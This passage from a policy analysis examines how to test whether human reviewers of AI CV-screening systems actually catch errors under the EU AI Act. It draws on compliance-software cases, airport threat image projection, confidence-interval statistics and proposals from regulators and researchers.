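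Self-assessment also makes the standards more important, since a provider that checks its own work needs to know precisely what to check. The JRC wanted the oversight standard to lead to "verifiable outcomes" and to set criteria for testing whether oversight measures reduce risk, with people taking part where necessary. If the standard does that, self-assessment could be quite demanding.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, argued in a complaint to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the writing of AI standards and that the public can't see whom the experts work for. It wants CEN and CENELEC's committees to publish their minutes, and consultants to disclose their clients. It cites a 2016 judgment, *James Elliott Construction*, which treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and argues that the people who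 write them should therefore follow the same principles of openness as other lawmakers.

The European Commission replied that standardisation is a private activity, driven by the market and by consensus, and that its own task is to monitor the process and check the result. Seven of its officials observe the committee, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. CEN and CENELEC must report every six months on how they have involved small companies and civil society. The European Parliament and member states can object to a standard after the Commission has cited it. But when Corporate Europe Observatory asked for the experts' affiliations, the Commission said it had no documents showing them.

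The consumer organisation ANEC contributed to the quality management standard from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). ANEC's involvement answers the charge that only industry takes part, but not the complaint that a few companies hold most of the seats.

The Commission's final review is a safeguard where the Act is specific. Article 14 requires two people to confirm a biometric match, so the Commission could hardly accept a standard that required only one. The Act sets no threshold for automation bias, which gives the Commission much less to compare a draft with and leaves the committee a lot of freedom in writing the clause on testing. If that clause requires only a warning and a short quiz, and the Commission cites the standard without restriction, a screening company that supplies both will benefit from the presumption of conformity.

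## Compliance software in other fields

The AI Act's rules for hiring systems do not apply until December 2027, so there is no record yet of how employers with oversight software fare under them. But companies have long bought software to meet other duties, such as making websites accessible, asking visitors to consent to cookies and proving that data is secure, and regulators and researchers have tested some of the results.

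### An accessible website in 48 hours

American law requires many organisations to make their websites usable by people with disabilities. The usual standard is the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), a set of technical criteria. For example, people must be able to use a page with only a keyboard, and images need text descriptions that software can read aloud to blind people.

accessiBe sells accessWidget, a plug-in that adjusts a site's pages as people visit them, without permanently changing the site's code. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, accessiBe advertised that any business could "meet ADA and WCAG compliance in 48 hours for only $490 per year" (the ADA is the Americans with Disabilities Act). The customer had to add only one line of code, and the plug-in would rescan the site every 24 hours to keep it compliant.

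The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, alleged that these claims were false, misleading or unsubstantiated. Manual tests of sites with the plug-in had revealed many barriers. The description of one picture of steak was "Brown bread on white ceramic plate". A blind visitor to another site would have heard a five-star rating read out as a "previous" button. According to the FTC, accessiBe's own testers had found errors on nearly all the websites they tested.

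The FTC gives no overall failure rate and does not compare the same sites with and without the plug-in, so the plug-in may still have removed some barriers. Image recognition has also improved since then, and a current tool would probably recognise the steak. However, accessiBe promised full compliance, and one serious barrier would break that promise.

Reviews that seemed impartial could also have misled customers. The FTC found that accessiBe had paid $1,900 for one of them and approved its text before publication.

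The case ended in a settlement that the FTC finalized in April 2025. The FTC's *Decision and Order* required accessiBe to pay $1 million and bars it from claiming that its product makes websites compliant unless it has "competent and reliable evidence", meaning tests or studies conducted objectively by qualified people using methods their profession accepts. The company neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and it can still sell the plug-in. It had once claimed on its home page that 167,743 businesses trusted it, so the payment came to about $6 per business.

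accessiBe's customers remained legally responsible for making their websites accessible. The law firm Fredrikson notes that plaintiffs have sued scores of companies that used accessiBe over inaccessible websites. In its *Comments to the Federal Trade Commission Regarding the accessiBe Consent Order* (2025), the National Federation of the Blind says it publicly objected to the company's practices in July 2021. The FTC announced its action three and a half years later. Another commenter, the company Accessible Web, told the FTC (2025) that well-meaning website owners who use an ineffective product delay buying a better one.

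### Cookie banners and who sets them up

Websites in the EU need visitors' consent before storing cookies for purposes such as advertising, and refusing must be as easy as accepting. Many site owners buy a consent management platform, which displays the banner, records the answer and passes it to advertisers.

In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020) examined 680 popular British websites that used one of the five leading consent platforms. They checked three minimum conditions: visitors had to consent by a clear action, refusing everything had to take no more clicks than accepting everything, and no optional boxes could be ticked in advance. Only 80 of the sites, or 11.8%, met all three. Of those 80, 73 used QuantCast. Seven of the 401 sites that used the other four platforms passed.

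One of those four was OneTrust, which now also sells software for AI oversight. Three of the 165 sites using its product passed, which shows that owners could set it up lawfully but most had not. Nouwens and colleagues could not tell whether the owners had chosen the unlawful settings themselves, followed the vendor's encouragement or failed to update an old version.

Website owners who rely on targeted advertising had a motive to use banners that break the law, because such banners earn them more money, at least until someone complains. In an experiment with 40 people in the United States, Nouwens and colleagues found that removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised the consent rate by 22 to 23 percentage points.

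Later figures are better. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) used web archives to study sites in 30 European countries. Among 2,479 sites that had a banner throughout the period, the share offering both "accept" and "reject" rose from 2.9% in September 2018 to 30.7% in September 2024. This test is looser than the British study's, because the reject option could be on a later page of the banner.

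By 2024, 55% of sites using Cookiebot and 49% of those using OneTrust offered an option to reject cookies, compared with 27% of sites without a consent platform. Among sites using the free tool Cookies Consent, 13% did. Sites that bought a leading platform therefore complied more often, but owners who care about the law may be more likely to pay for one.

Dimova and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to website owners under pressure from regulators and campaigners. Sites with and without a platform improved at similar times, for instance after the French regulator penalised Google and Meta in December 2021 for not offering "reject" alongside "accept". In May 2021 the campaign group noyb sent complaints to 500 websites that already used OneTrust, and by August 42% had fixed the faults.

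The study has weaknesses. Its tool found only about half of the banners a person could find, so the trend is more reliable than the exact percentages. One of the researchers also works for the French regulator, whose influence the study partly measures.

### A regulator that tested 1,000 websites

The best counterexample also involves cookies. In January 2025 the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) announced that it would bring the country's 1,000 most popular websites into line with the law. It had already checked the top 200 and written to 134 of them about its concerns (ICO, 2025).

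The regulator tested whether a site stored advertising cookies before the visitor had chosen, whether refusing was as easy as accepting, and whether the site stored such cookies without consent. The ICO reported that 979 of the 1,000 sites had passed by December, 415 without intervention and 564 only after it contacted them. It first wrote to the owners, then opened investigations where letters had not worked, and threatened formal enforcement in 17 cases.

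The ICO also approached the platforms, which supplied nearly 80% of the top 500 sites. The vendors changed their products to make their banner options "compliant by default". A vendor that corrects its standard banner can spare thousands of customers the work of finding out what the law requires and changing the settings themselves. Buyers of compliance software hope to avoid that work, and in this case they seem to have done so.

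The ICO does not separate the effect of the new defaults from that of its letters, so the software's contribution is unclear. The ICO is also reporting on its own campaign. Sites that passed could have changed their banners after the test, so it plans to keep testing. Still, a rise from 415 to 979 is too large to dismiss, and it happened in a market where vendors had been selling compliance software for years with much poorer results.

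### Security certificates and the Delve allegations

Business customers usually cannot inspect how a supplier protects their data, so they ask for documents such as a SOC 2 report, in which an auditor assesses the supplier's controls, or a certificate under the security standard ISO 27001. Contracts often require these documents even where no law does. The American start-up Delve sold software to help companies get them quickly, and also offered help with laws including the GDPR.

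In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve of fabricating evidence of security controls and producing identical audit reports. The writer also alleged that the certifications came from unaccredited firms overseas, according to the business magazine Inc. Several customers announced they were moving to competitors. Delve also left Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed it. MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2026), describes this as a removal, but Delve's co-founder Selin Kocalar called it "parting ways".

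Delve denies the allegations. Its founders called them "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower" and said that the posts mixed fabricated claims with screenshots and data taken out of context. The company says the reports are similar because they use standard industry templates. In a blog post quoted by the Indian website Infinity Compliance, it said that it had "never signed an audit report", because independent auditors review the evidence and issue the final certificates.

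These allegations are still disputed, so they do not count as a measured failure of compliance software. But even if Delve is right that the vendor only prepares the documents and the auditor is responsible for the conclusion, a customer who pays for fast certification still has to find out whether the auditor checked anything. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certificates may be held responsible for them.

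The argument began only after a leak, which Delve describes as an attack. Nobody could have started it by visiting the customers' websites, because a report on security controls looks much the same whether or not the controls exist.

### When bought compliance works

| Case | What an outsider can test | Result | Who came under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility plug-in | Whether people with disabilities can use the page | Errors on nearly all sites that accessiBe's staff tested | Customers, through lawsuits; later the vendor, over its advertising |
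| Cookie platforms, UK, 2019 | Whether the banner offers a fair choice | 11.8% of sites met three minimum conditions | Few sites or vendors |
| Cookie banners, UK, 2025 | The same, and which cookies the site stores | 97.9% of sites passed | Site owners directly; vendors through talks with the regulator |
| Security certification | Little beyond the documents | Disputed | Delve and its customers |

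It helps a great deal when outsiders can see the outcome. Anyone could have tested the pages of accessiBe's customers or the British websites of 2019, but that was not enough. The results improved once a regulator tested all the pages, told each owner what was wrong and was ready to penalise those who did nothing.

The seller's responsibility seems to matter less than one might expect. The ICO sent threatening letters to website owners and only negotiated with the platforms. The platforms changed their defaults anyway, perhaps to spare their customers such letters. The FTC did hold a seller responsible, but for its advertising claims. A vendor can comply with such an order by promising less, which helps future buyers but does not change existing websites.

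The software must also be able to do the whole task. A platform can show two equal buttons and block cookies until the visitor presses one, on every visit. accessiBe's plug-in had to identify the purpose of each picture and button on an unfamiliar website, which was much harder.

Four cases are too few to prove a rule, but they suggest that a company can rely on compliance software it buys when the software itself produces the required result, someone independent regularly checks that result, and whoever controls the settings suffers if the result fails the check.

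### A banner and a recruiter

Some functions of an oversight package, such as the stop button, meet these conditions about as well as a cookie banner does. Vendors could also improve their defaults, for instance by hiding the system's score until the recruiter has entered a verdict. If a regulator persuaded the main vendors to do this, thousands of employers would get the better design without reading any research.

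The comparison fails at the recruiter's decision. Cookie consent also depends on a person, but the ICO does not test whether visitors choose wisely. In the experiment by Nouwens and colleagues, 93% of interactions never went beyond the first page of the banner. A site can pass the ICO's test even if every visitor presses a button without reading, because visitors are free to be careless with their own data. A recruiter who presses a button without reading someone else's application is not providing effective oversight, even if the software works as designed.

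If a regulator copied the British campaign and tested the oversight packages of 1,000 employers, it could check whether recruiters are able to override a recommendation, but not whether they notice when they should. Better defaults also could not even out the differences in recruiters' experience and workload.

People also have more trouble noticing when a failure of oversight has harmed them. A blind customer who cannot complete a reservation form knows that the website does not work, and can complain or sue. But the applicant who worked in Toronto receives an ordinary rejection letter and has no reason to suspect that a recruiter confirmed the rejection without reviewing it.

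For these reasons, an oversight package is harder to rely on than a cookie platform. In this respect it is closer to security certification, where outsiders mostly see documents. A buyer can still use the FTC's standard and ask the vendor for competent and reliable evidence. A demonstration is enough to support a claim that the product has a stop button. A vendor that promises effective oversight would need a study in which reviewers caught more errors with its product than without it.

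## Records and tests that can show whether oversight works

An oversight package records a lot about every review, so a buyer might look in its log for evidence that oversight works before asking for a study.

### What an employer can read from the log

Very short review times are a reason to investigate, but averages can hide them. A recruiter who spends two minutes on half the CVs and four seconds on the other half averages 62 seconds, so the employer has to look at the individual times. A short review can still be adequate, because an experienced recruiter might find the job in Toronto on a CV in 15 seconds.

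The override rate limits how high the detection rate can be, as it did for the Polish counsellors. The employer can calculate that limit only if it roughly knows the system's error rate, which may change with the next update.

A high override rate is just as hard to interpret, because the system may be giving bad advice or the recruiter may be rejecting good advice. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, advises that a system that needs frequent intervention has design faults and should not be in use.

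The reasons recruiters enter are more useful because someone can check whether a reason such as "Employed abroad, no gap" is true. If recruiters gave that reason for thirty overrides in a month, the screening company would know what to repair. However, a package that asks for reasons only after an override collects none for the errors the recruiter missed. People who must type a reason forty times a day also tend to paste the last one. In the forum discussion *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, Mototsugu Shiraki proposes recording which alternatives the reviewer considered, which parts of the AI's output they accepted and what remained uncertain. These records would be better evidence, but keeping them would make overriding even slower.

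Escalations are cases that a recruiter passes to a colleague or superior. They reveal doubts that the override rate misses, and the log can show whether anyone replied. A recruiter who has escalated nothing in a year may have had no doubtful cases, or may have held back because the manager dislikes interruptions. Escalations also don't reveal errors that recruiters never suspected.

The EDPS also recommends documenting how often overseers agree with each other. Frequent disagreement suggests unclear instructions, but agreement is less informative because two recruiters who approve everything will always agree.

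### Two reviewers with the same override rate

Suppose reviewers A and B each check 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs caught (of 100) | 60 | 15 |
| Correct outputs wrongly rejected (of 900) | 18 | 63 |
| Total overrides | 78 | 78 |
| Override rate | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| Wrong decisions left after the review | 58 | 148 |

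Each reviewer has 78 overrides in the log, and they could also have spent the same time on each case and escalated equally often. Without a reviewer, there would have been 100 wrong decisions. A reduces that number by almost half, while B increases it, so the employer would be better off with no reviewer than with B.

Even an employer that knows the system's error rate can conclude only that each reviewer caught at most 78 of the 100 errors. Comparing the accuracy of reviewers A and B requires knowing which outputs were wrong.

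An expert can find out by rereading some of the decisions. If the expert checked all the overrides, 60 of A's 78 would be right, but only 15 of B's. That would tell the two reviewers apart, but it would not show how many errors they had missed. To find those, the expert would also have to reread recommendations the reviewers accepted, preferably without seeing their verdicts.

The EDPS suggests sampling logs at a fixed rate, such as 10%, and including both positive and negative outcomes. A 10% sample of A's cases would contain about ten errors, six of which A had caught. Ten errors are too few to reliably estimate the share A catches. To find 30 errors, the expert would have to reread about 300 cases, or 3,000 if the system were wrong only 1% of the time.

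Planting 30 errors and counting how many the reviewer catches takes much less work. AESIA's "forced error" mode makes this kind of seeded-error test possible.

### False weapons in real luggage

Airports have long used such tests. Their security officers, called screeners, search X-ray images of luggage for weapons and explosives. Real bombs are so rare that a screener's ordinary record cannot show whether they would notice one. Many airports therefore use threat image projection (TIP), software that inserts false threats:

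1. The software selects a small share of bags, typically 1% to 4%, and projects a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb onto the image of each one.
2. The screener presses a button if they suspect a threat.
3. A message tells the screener whether the threat was false. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it. If the software had not inserted anything, staff inspect the bag further.
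4. If the screener lets a false threat through, a message reports the miss.
5. The software stores each result under the screener's name or number and calculates a hit rate, which is the detection rate for false threats.

TIP can also train screeners, because it makes threats less rare and its messages let them learn from each miss.

The same could happen with recruiters. When a system is wrong only 1% of the time, a reviewer as sensitive as A may catch two errors in ten. If planted errors make up another 3% of the cases and the reviewer adjusts to them, the reviewer catches about four in ten, but also wrongly rejects about six correct outputs in 1,000 instead of one. These figures are calculations from signal detection theory, and no experiment with recruiters has confirmed them.

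For these tests, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), in its version of January 2020, requires that the software give screeners no hint before or during a projection. Each screener must log in with a unique identifier, and the system must be able to store individual results for at least 12 months. A national authority must regularly check that the false threats are realistic and relevant and that the image library is up to date.

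Airports have some choice about using TIP. Under the European Commission's original training rules (2015), X-ray operators could either practise with TIP on the job, using a library of at least 6,000 images of 1,500 different threat articles, or do at least six hours of image training and testing every six months in a classroom or on a computer.

Operators must also renew their certificates at least every three years. Since January 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (2025) has required that renewal include a theory test or interview, an evaluation of performance at work or a practical test, and a standardised test with X-ray images. An operator who does not pass within a reasonable time, normally three months, loses the right to do the job. A training institute that certifies operators for the authority must be fully independent of their employers.

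The rules are not always fully applied. The European Commission's *2025 Annual Report on the Implementation of Regulation (EC) N° 300/2008* (2026) notes that some national authorities had not carried out enough tests in all the required areas, and that the certification of X-ray operators still needs to become more uniform.

### How many errors a test needs

A reviewer who catches 24 of 30 planted errors has a measured detection rate of 80%, but a lucky reviewer with a lower true rate could get the same result. A 95% confidence interval shows the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. One common formula, the Wilson interval, is

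[h + k²/2n ± k√(h(1 − h)/n + k²/4n²)] / (1 + k²/n)

where h is the measured detection rate, n is the number of planted errors and k is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

| Errors caught | Measured detection rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 31% to 83% |
| 24 of 30 | 80% | 63% to 90% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |
| 240 of 300 | 80% | 75% to 84% |

Using ten times as many errors makes the interval only about three times narrower. The number an employer needs depends on what it wants to know. Thirty errors are enough to tell A from B, because A would catch about 18 and B about five, and the intervals for those results do not overlap.

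A test with 30 errors is too small to show whether a reviewer meets a pass mark of 80%. A reviewer who catches 70% of errors in the long run would still catch 24 or more of the 30 about 16% of the time, and one who catches exactly 80% in the long run would catch fewer than 24 about 39% of the time. An employer that withheld bonuses based on such a test would often penalize reviewers who met the standard but were unlucky.

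The test must also include outputs that the employer knows to be correct. Otherwise a recruiter could get a perfect score by overriding everything. If a recruiter wrongly rejects two of 100 correct outputs, the interval for the false alarm rate runs from about 0.6% to 7%. That range includes A's rate of 2% and reaches B's rate of 7%, so measuring false alarms may take several hundred cases.

An employer could pool the results of ten recruiters who each see 30 planted errors. This gives 300 results, but the interval of 75% to 84% would be too narrow if all ten saw the same 30 errors, because those errors might be easy and showing them to more people would not correct that.

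The most thorough evidence on how many false threats a fair score requires comes from one European airport. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analyses almost 1.2 million false threats that 728 screeners saw between July 2015 and June 2019. It measures reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners. At a reliability of 0.7, the other 30% comes from chance, for instance because some screeners got easier images.

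Reliability increased with the number of false threats, as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts:

r₂ = k·r₁ / [1 + (k − 1)·r₁]

Here r₁ is the reliability of the original test, r₂ is the reliability of a longer one, and k is how many times longer it is. In the first half-year, a screener needed 93 false threats for a reliability of 0.7. A test with 159 false threats is 1.71 times as long, so its reliability is 1.71 × 0.7 / (1 + 0.71 × 0.7), or 0.8.

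Buser and colleagues cite advice that a reliability of 0.7 is enough for comparing groups, but that a test with consequences for individuals needs at least 0.8. By the last half-year, a screener had to see 324 false threats for the test to reach 0.8, and 82% of screeners had seen fewer. The average hit rate had risen above 90%, so most screeners' scores were too similar to tell them apart. The screeners may have become better at the job or learned to recognise the images, but it is unclear from the data which. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average approaches 90%.

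A recruiter who spends two minutes on each CV reads 240 a day. If 2.9% of these contain planted errors, which was the rate at the airport, the recruiter sees about seven a day, and a test with 300 planted errors takes about 43 working days. Reading the seven CVs takes 14 minutes a day.

### Covert tests

Screeners' hit rate for false threats is useful only if it predicts how well they find real ones. Airports can check this with covert tests, in which someone tries to carry a real prohibited item through security. Buser and colleagues compared the two measures using 1,184 covert tests of cabin baggage.

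Screeners found the item in 79% of these tests. Those whose hit rate on false threats was one standard deviation higher had almost 1.5 times the odds of finding it. An earlier study had found such a link in one dataset but not in another.

Screeners caught a larger share of the false threats than of the threats in the covert tests, so a screener who catches 90% of false threats will probably miss more than one real threat in ten. Scores on false threats are good for comparing screeners or tracking changes, but they overstate how safe the airport is.

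EU inspectors carried out 24 tests at Cologne-Bonn airport in February 2016, trying to smuggle items past security, according to DW's *Cologne airport fails security, privatization blamed* (2016). Staff found six of 12 items in the secret tests and three of 12 when they had been warned. It seems implausible that a warning would make staff worse at finding items, and there were too few tests to show that it did. The confidence intervals for the detection rates are 25% to 75% for the secret tests and 9% to 53% for the others.

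The company that employed the screeners was surprised by the results and told The Local that its staff had passed 98% of the German federal police's tests. The gap between 50% and 98% is too large to be chance, so the two sets of tests probably differed in difficulty. In Buser and colleagues' data, the odds of finding the item were only about an eighth as high in the most complex tests as in the simplest. A pass rate therefore means little unless the reader knows how hard the test was.

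Tests can reveal failures that then go uncorrected, as has happened in US airport screening. International Airport Review reported that screeners failed about 80% of covert tests in 2017, a figure ABC News got from an unnamed source. The official results are classified. GAO (2019), the audit office of the US Congress, found that a new process for correcting weaknesses discovered in such tests had not yet resolved any of them. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* describes a later audit whose serious concerns had gone unanswered for five months.

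Unlike planted images, covert tests cover the whole checkpoint, including bag searches and pat-downs. An employer could run a similar test by having an invented applicant with three years in Toronto apply for a real vacancy. An invitation would mean either that the system was right or that the recruiter caught its error and the override took effect. If the applicant is rejected, the employer can use the log to find where the process failed. But each application tests only one case, and it tests the recruiter only if the system makes the mistake.

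### Tests with the users of medical devices

Airports test people who already do the job, while makers of medical devices have to test users before selling the product. A nurse who misreads the display of an infusion pump, which feeds drugs into a vein, can give a fatal dose even if the pump works perfectly. Regulators therefore treat user mistakes as a risk that the manufacturer must reduce.

Under the international standard IEC 62366-1, the manufacturer works out how users could cause harm, tests early designs with users and corrects the faults. It then tests the finished design in a summative evaluation.

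The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls this last step human factors validation. Its 2016 guidance recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users, such as nurses and patients. Participants should resemble the device's users, receive similar training and work in realistic conditions. Each participant carries out the critical tasks, where a mistake could cause serious harm. Observers record mistakes and near misses, then ask participants why they happened.

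The FDA requires the manufacturer to explain every serious mistake and consider whether a better design would prevent it, but sets no general pass mark. This approach suits small groups, because 15 people are too few to measure an error rate accurately. If 18% of all nurses would make a certain mistake, there is about a 5% chance that none of 15 tested nurses makes it.

A screening company could use the method almost unchanged. It could ask 15 recruiters from companies like its customers to review CVs with planted errors, and talk to them about each error they missed. If nine of them say they never noticed the link to the employment history, the company should move the link.

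For some software that marks suspicious areas on scans, the FDA has also asked for studies that come closer to measuring oversight. Doctors read the same images with and without the software, and researchers compare their accuracy. A vendor of an oversight package could copy this design. A contributor to The Parliament Magazine proposed making randomised trials of human oversight part of the AI Act's conformity assessments.

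Any test before sale can miss mistakes that people make in real use. A nurse who sets a pump correctly in a quiet test room may still set it wrong at four in the morning.

### Where planted errors mislead

Planted errors can look artificial. Buser and colleagues cite earlier research in which screeners at one international airport thought about a third of the false threats looked unrealistic. A recruiter might similarly notice that the planted CVs all have the same layout or that none of the applicants can be found online. The recruiter would then score well on the test and still miss the system's real errors. The employer can reduce this problem by planting errors the system has actually made.

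People also behave differently when they know when they are being tested. On an announced test day, a recruiter will probably read every CV with care, so the result shows what the recruiter can do rather than what they usually do. If planted errors are spread over the year, the recruiter cannot keep that up all year. The airport screeners knew that the software monitored them, but not which bags contained false threats. An employer can be equally open by telling recruiters that tests take place without saying when.

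Errors planted to test a reviewer can harm people if they enter live decisions. For example, an employer might mark a good applicant's CV "reject" to see whether the recruiter objects. If the recruiter confirms the rejection and the letter goes out, the employer has turned down a real person because of a test. The employer can avoid this by using invented applicants or old cases, and by blocking any letter from a test case.

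In medicine or child protection, even an invented case takes time away from real ones. The EDPS therefore recommends planting anomalies regularly only where this neither harms individuals nor impairs the overseers' work. Otherwise, an organisation can use a separate practice session, but everyone will then know about the test.

The hardest problem with planting errors is that the employer can only plant the kinds it has thought of. A recruiter may catch 95% of the cases where the system mistakes a job abroad for an employment gap, yet never notice that the system marks down everyone from a university whose name it misreads. So the employer also needs someone to reread a random sample of real decisions, and can then add any new kinds of error that person finds to the test.

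Planted errors also have to be clearly wrong, which excludes many of the decisions where human judgment matters most, such as whether an unusual applicant deserves a chance. Laux and Ruschemeier give court judgments as the extreme case, because only another legal procedure can establish whether one is correct. A test made up of obvious mistakes may therefore show little about how the overseer handles difficult cases.

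### A test that software can run

Software is very good at measuring whether a recruiter notices errors. To run a seeded-error test, an oversight package would have to add a few functions to its queue and log:

- mix test cases into the queue at random, at a rate the employer sets
- show them in exactly the same way as real ones
- keep them out of the hiring process, so that no letter goes out and no statistics change
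- tell the recruiter afterwards which errors they missed
- calculate the detection rate and the false alarm rate, with their intervals

None of this is difficult to program, and airports have used similar software for years. The system that Buser and colleagues studied recorded only the total number of bags without false threats that screeners rejected. Many of those bags contained a forbidden item, such as a bottle of water, so the researchers could not calculate a false alarm rate or d′, which depends on it. A hiring package could improve on this by including CVs with recommendations that experts have confirmed as correct, and could then calculate both.

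The package could also test its own features, for instance by showing explanations for a random half of the test cases. If 50 customers each contributed 30 planted errors, the vendor would have 1,500 results from real workplaces, more than most published experiments have.

A vendor that sells the package and also chooses the test errors has a reason to choose easy ones. For British airports, the Department for Transport's *Threat image projection library* lists the approved set of false threats. Employers have no such list, so they need to write at least some of the test cases themselves, starting with mistakes their recruiters have already found.

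## What regulators could require

The AI Act does not expressly require employers to measure how many of a screening system's errors their recruiters catch. Several researchers and the EDPS have proposed ways to change that. Some of their proposals need new legislation, while others need only a better standard or a different question on a form.

### Who has to prove that oversight works

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green proposes that a public agency justify an algorithm in writing before adopting it. Regulators would assume that human oversight does not work until the agency shows that it does.

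The evidence would come from two rounds of experiments. Developers would first test the algorithm online with members of the public, which is quick and cheap, to see where people go wrong and try out remedies. They would then test it with practitioners. If both rounds went well, the agency could propose using the algorithm, with a plan for monitoring its staff afterwards, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.

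The agency would then publish its case and seek approval from the public or an elected body. Green models this step on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a 2018 ordinance requires city departments to get the City Council's approval before using surveillance technology.

Under this proposal, a European city that wanted the CV-screening system would have to publish its recruiters' test results and win a vote. A furniture manufacturer would not have to do either, because the proposal covers only public bodies. The AI Act requires public bodies to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights but does not require a vote, so a general duty to seek approval would need new law.

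The experiments and the vote would cost money and probably take months. The evidence rule would probably stop some agencies from adopting a system on the promise that someone will check its output. The benefit of the vote is less certain. Councillors might approve a bad system because it is cheap, and Green does not report whether the Cambridge procedure has improved any decisions.

*Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023), a policy brief on the draft AI Act, called for mandatory tests of human oversight in the conformity assessment of every high-risk system. The simplest test would compare outcomes under human oversight with what they would have been without it. The final Act contains no such requirement.

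If all mistakes count equally, a recruiter passes this test by correcting more recommendations than they spoil:

H × p > F × (1 − p)

Here H is the detection rate, F is the false alarm rate and p is the share of recommendations that are wrong. Suppose a recruiter catches 75% of errors and wrongly rejects 3% of correct recommendations. If 10% of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, the recruiter corrects 75 and wrongly rejects 27 correct ones. If only 1% are wrong, the recruiter corrects seven or eight and wrongly rejects about 30. The same recruiter would then fail the test after the provider improved its system, unless the test counted a missed error as at least four times as bad as a false alarm.

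Walter also wants the tests to include feedback on past decisions. In an experiment by Biermann, Horton and Walter, explaining a biased algorithm helped more participants identify the bias but did not improve their average decision, while feedback improved both. Recognising bad advice and correcting it are separate skills, so a test should record the recruiter's final decision as well as whether they objected to the advice. In hiring, planted errors may be the best source of feedback.

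The provider would pay for Walter's tests, and would have a reason to repair a confusing interface before selling it.

### Standards and recommendations

Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the harmonised standard on human oversight refer to the current state of research on automation bias. Providers would then have to keep up with that research and check their remedies against it. This change needs no new legislation.

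They suggest that testing each oversight arrangement empirically could be the "gold standard", but expect lawmakers and standards bodies to find this too expensive to require for every high-risk system. Their alternative is a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified.

Requiring a reference to research would cost far less than requiring a trial. Its effect would depend on whether someone turned the research into instructions, because a small provider would struggle to judge why the same warning reduced errors in one experiment but not in another. The standards committee could publish a summary every year or two.

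That would give the committee even more influence. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman called on the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Corporate Europe Observatory had complained to the Ombudsman about this.

The standard is mainly for providers. The EDPS also recommends that organisations using automated systems give overseers enough time, suitable training and the freedom to override the system without fearing the consequences. If an overseer misses an error, the organisation should investigate its procedures and equipment before blaming that person.

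The EDPS also wants regular external audits. Auditors would check how far overseers depend on the system, whether they should see its output only after making their own judgement, whether the interface overloads them and whether the organisation welcomes disagreement. One such audit found that Spanish police followed VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. That rate is a reason to look closer, but it does not prove automation bias.

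Another recommendation is a second reviewer for critical decisions. For the 300 CVs, this would raise the review time from 10 hours to 20, so an employer would probably reserve it for disputed cases. The EDPS also relays Johann Laux's proposal to design oversight on the assumption that overseers can be mistaken or biased. Among other things, organisations would rotate auditors to keep them from growing too close to the people they audit, and disclose the results of oversight tests.

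These recommendations are not binding. The EDPS states that it is not interpreting the law, and it supervises only EU institutions. A national authority could still draw on the recommendations when deciding what "necessary support" means in Article 26 of the AI Act.

### An evidence file for the CV-screening system

The file below is a synthesis of these proposals. No authority requires it, and none of the proposals contains the whole list.

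| Item | Oversight vendor | Screening company (provider) | Employer (deployer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors the recruiter is meant to catch | Reports common reasons for overrides | Lists the known errors it could not remove | Adds errors found by rereading real decisions |
| Detection and false alarm rates | Runs the test and calculates the rates | Supplies results from a trial before sale | Provides the recruiters and some of the test cases |
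| Time per case | Records it | States how long a proper review takes | Sets the caseload and explains very short reviews |
| Authority to override | Logs each override and whether it took effect | Confirms that its system accepts overrides | Gives the recruiter written authority and shows that managers respect it |
| Results after each major update | Repeats the test | Announces the update and tests it first | Has its own recruiters take the new test |
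| Action when the detection rate is too low | Can hold letters automatically | Repairs the system | Decides in advance what to do, and does it |

For the employer in the example, the first entry might be "treats some jobs abroad as employment gaps". The second might be that recruiters caught 45 of 60 planted errors, a detection rate of 75% (95% confidence interval 63% to 84%), and wrongly rejected six of 200 correct recommendations, a false alarm rate of 3% (about 1% to 6%).

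The third entry helps show whether those results apply to daily work. If recruiters took two minutes per case in the test but spend 20 seconds on most real cases, the 75% is weak evidence of how they perform on the job. For the fourth, the employer could compare the overrides in the log with the invitations sent. If recruiters overrode 40 rejections and only 25 of those applicants received an invitation, someone should find out what happened to the other 15.

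Suppose the system is then updated, and recruiters catch only 15 of 30 planted errors in the next test. The interval, 33% to 67%, overlaps the earlier one, so the drop could be due to chance. The employer could hold all rejection letters for a second review while it runs a larger test. If that test confirms the drop, the screening company has to look for the cause, and the employer has to decide whether to keep using the system.

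The vendor can supply much of the measurement, but the employer has to provide something for every item except the list of known errors. The employer can only add to that list. An employer that buys the package and does nothing else would have a file with timestamps but no detection rate.

### What authorities can already demand

The rules for hiring systems do not apply yet, so no authority can have fined an employer under Article 26 for overseeing such a system poorly. Data protection authorities can already act against decisions that are automated in practice, and the Dutch authority's fine against Uber in August 2026 suggests that the fines can be large.

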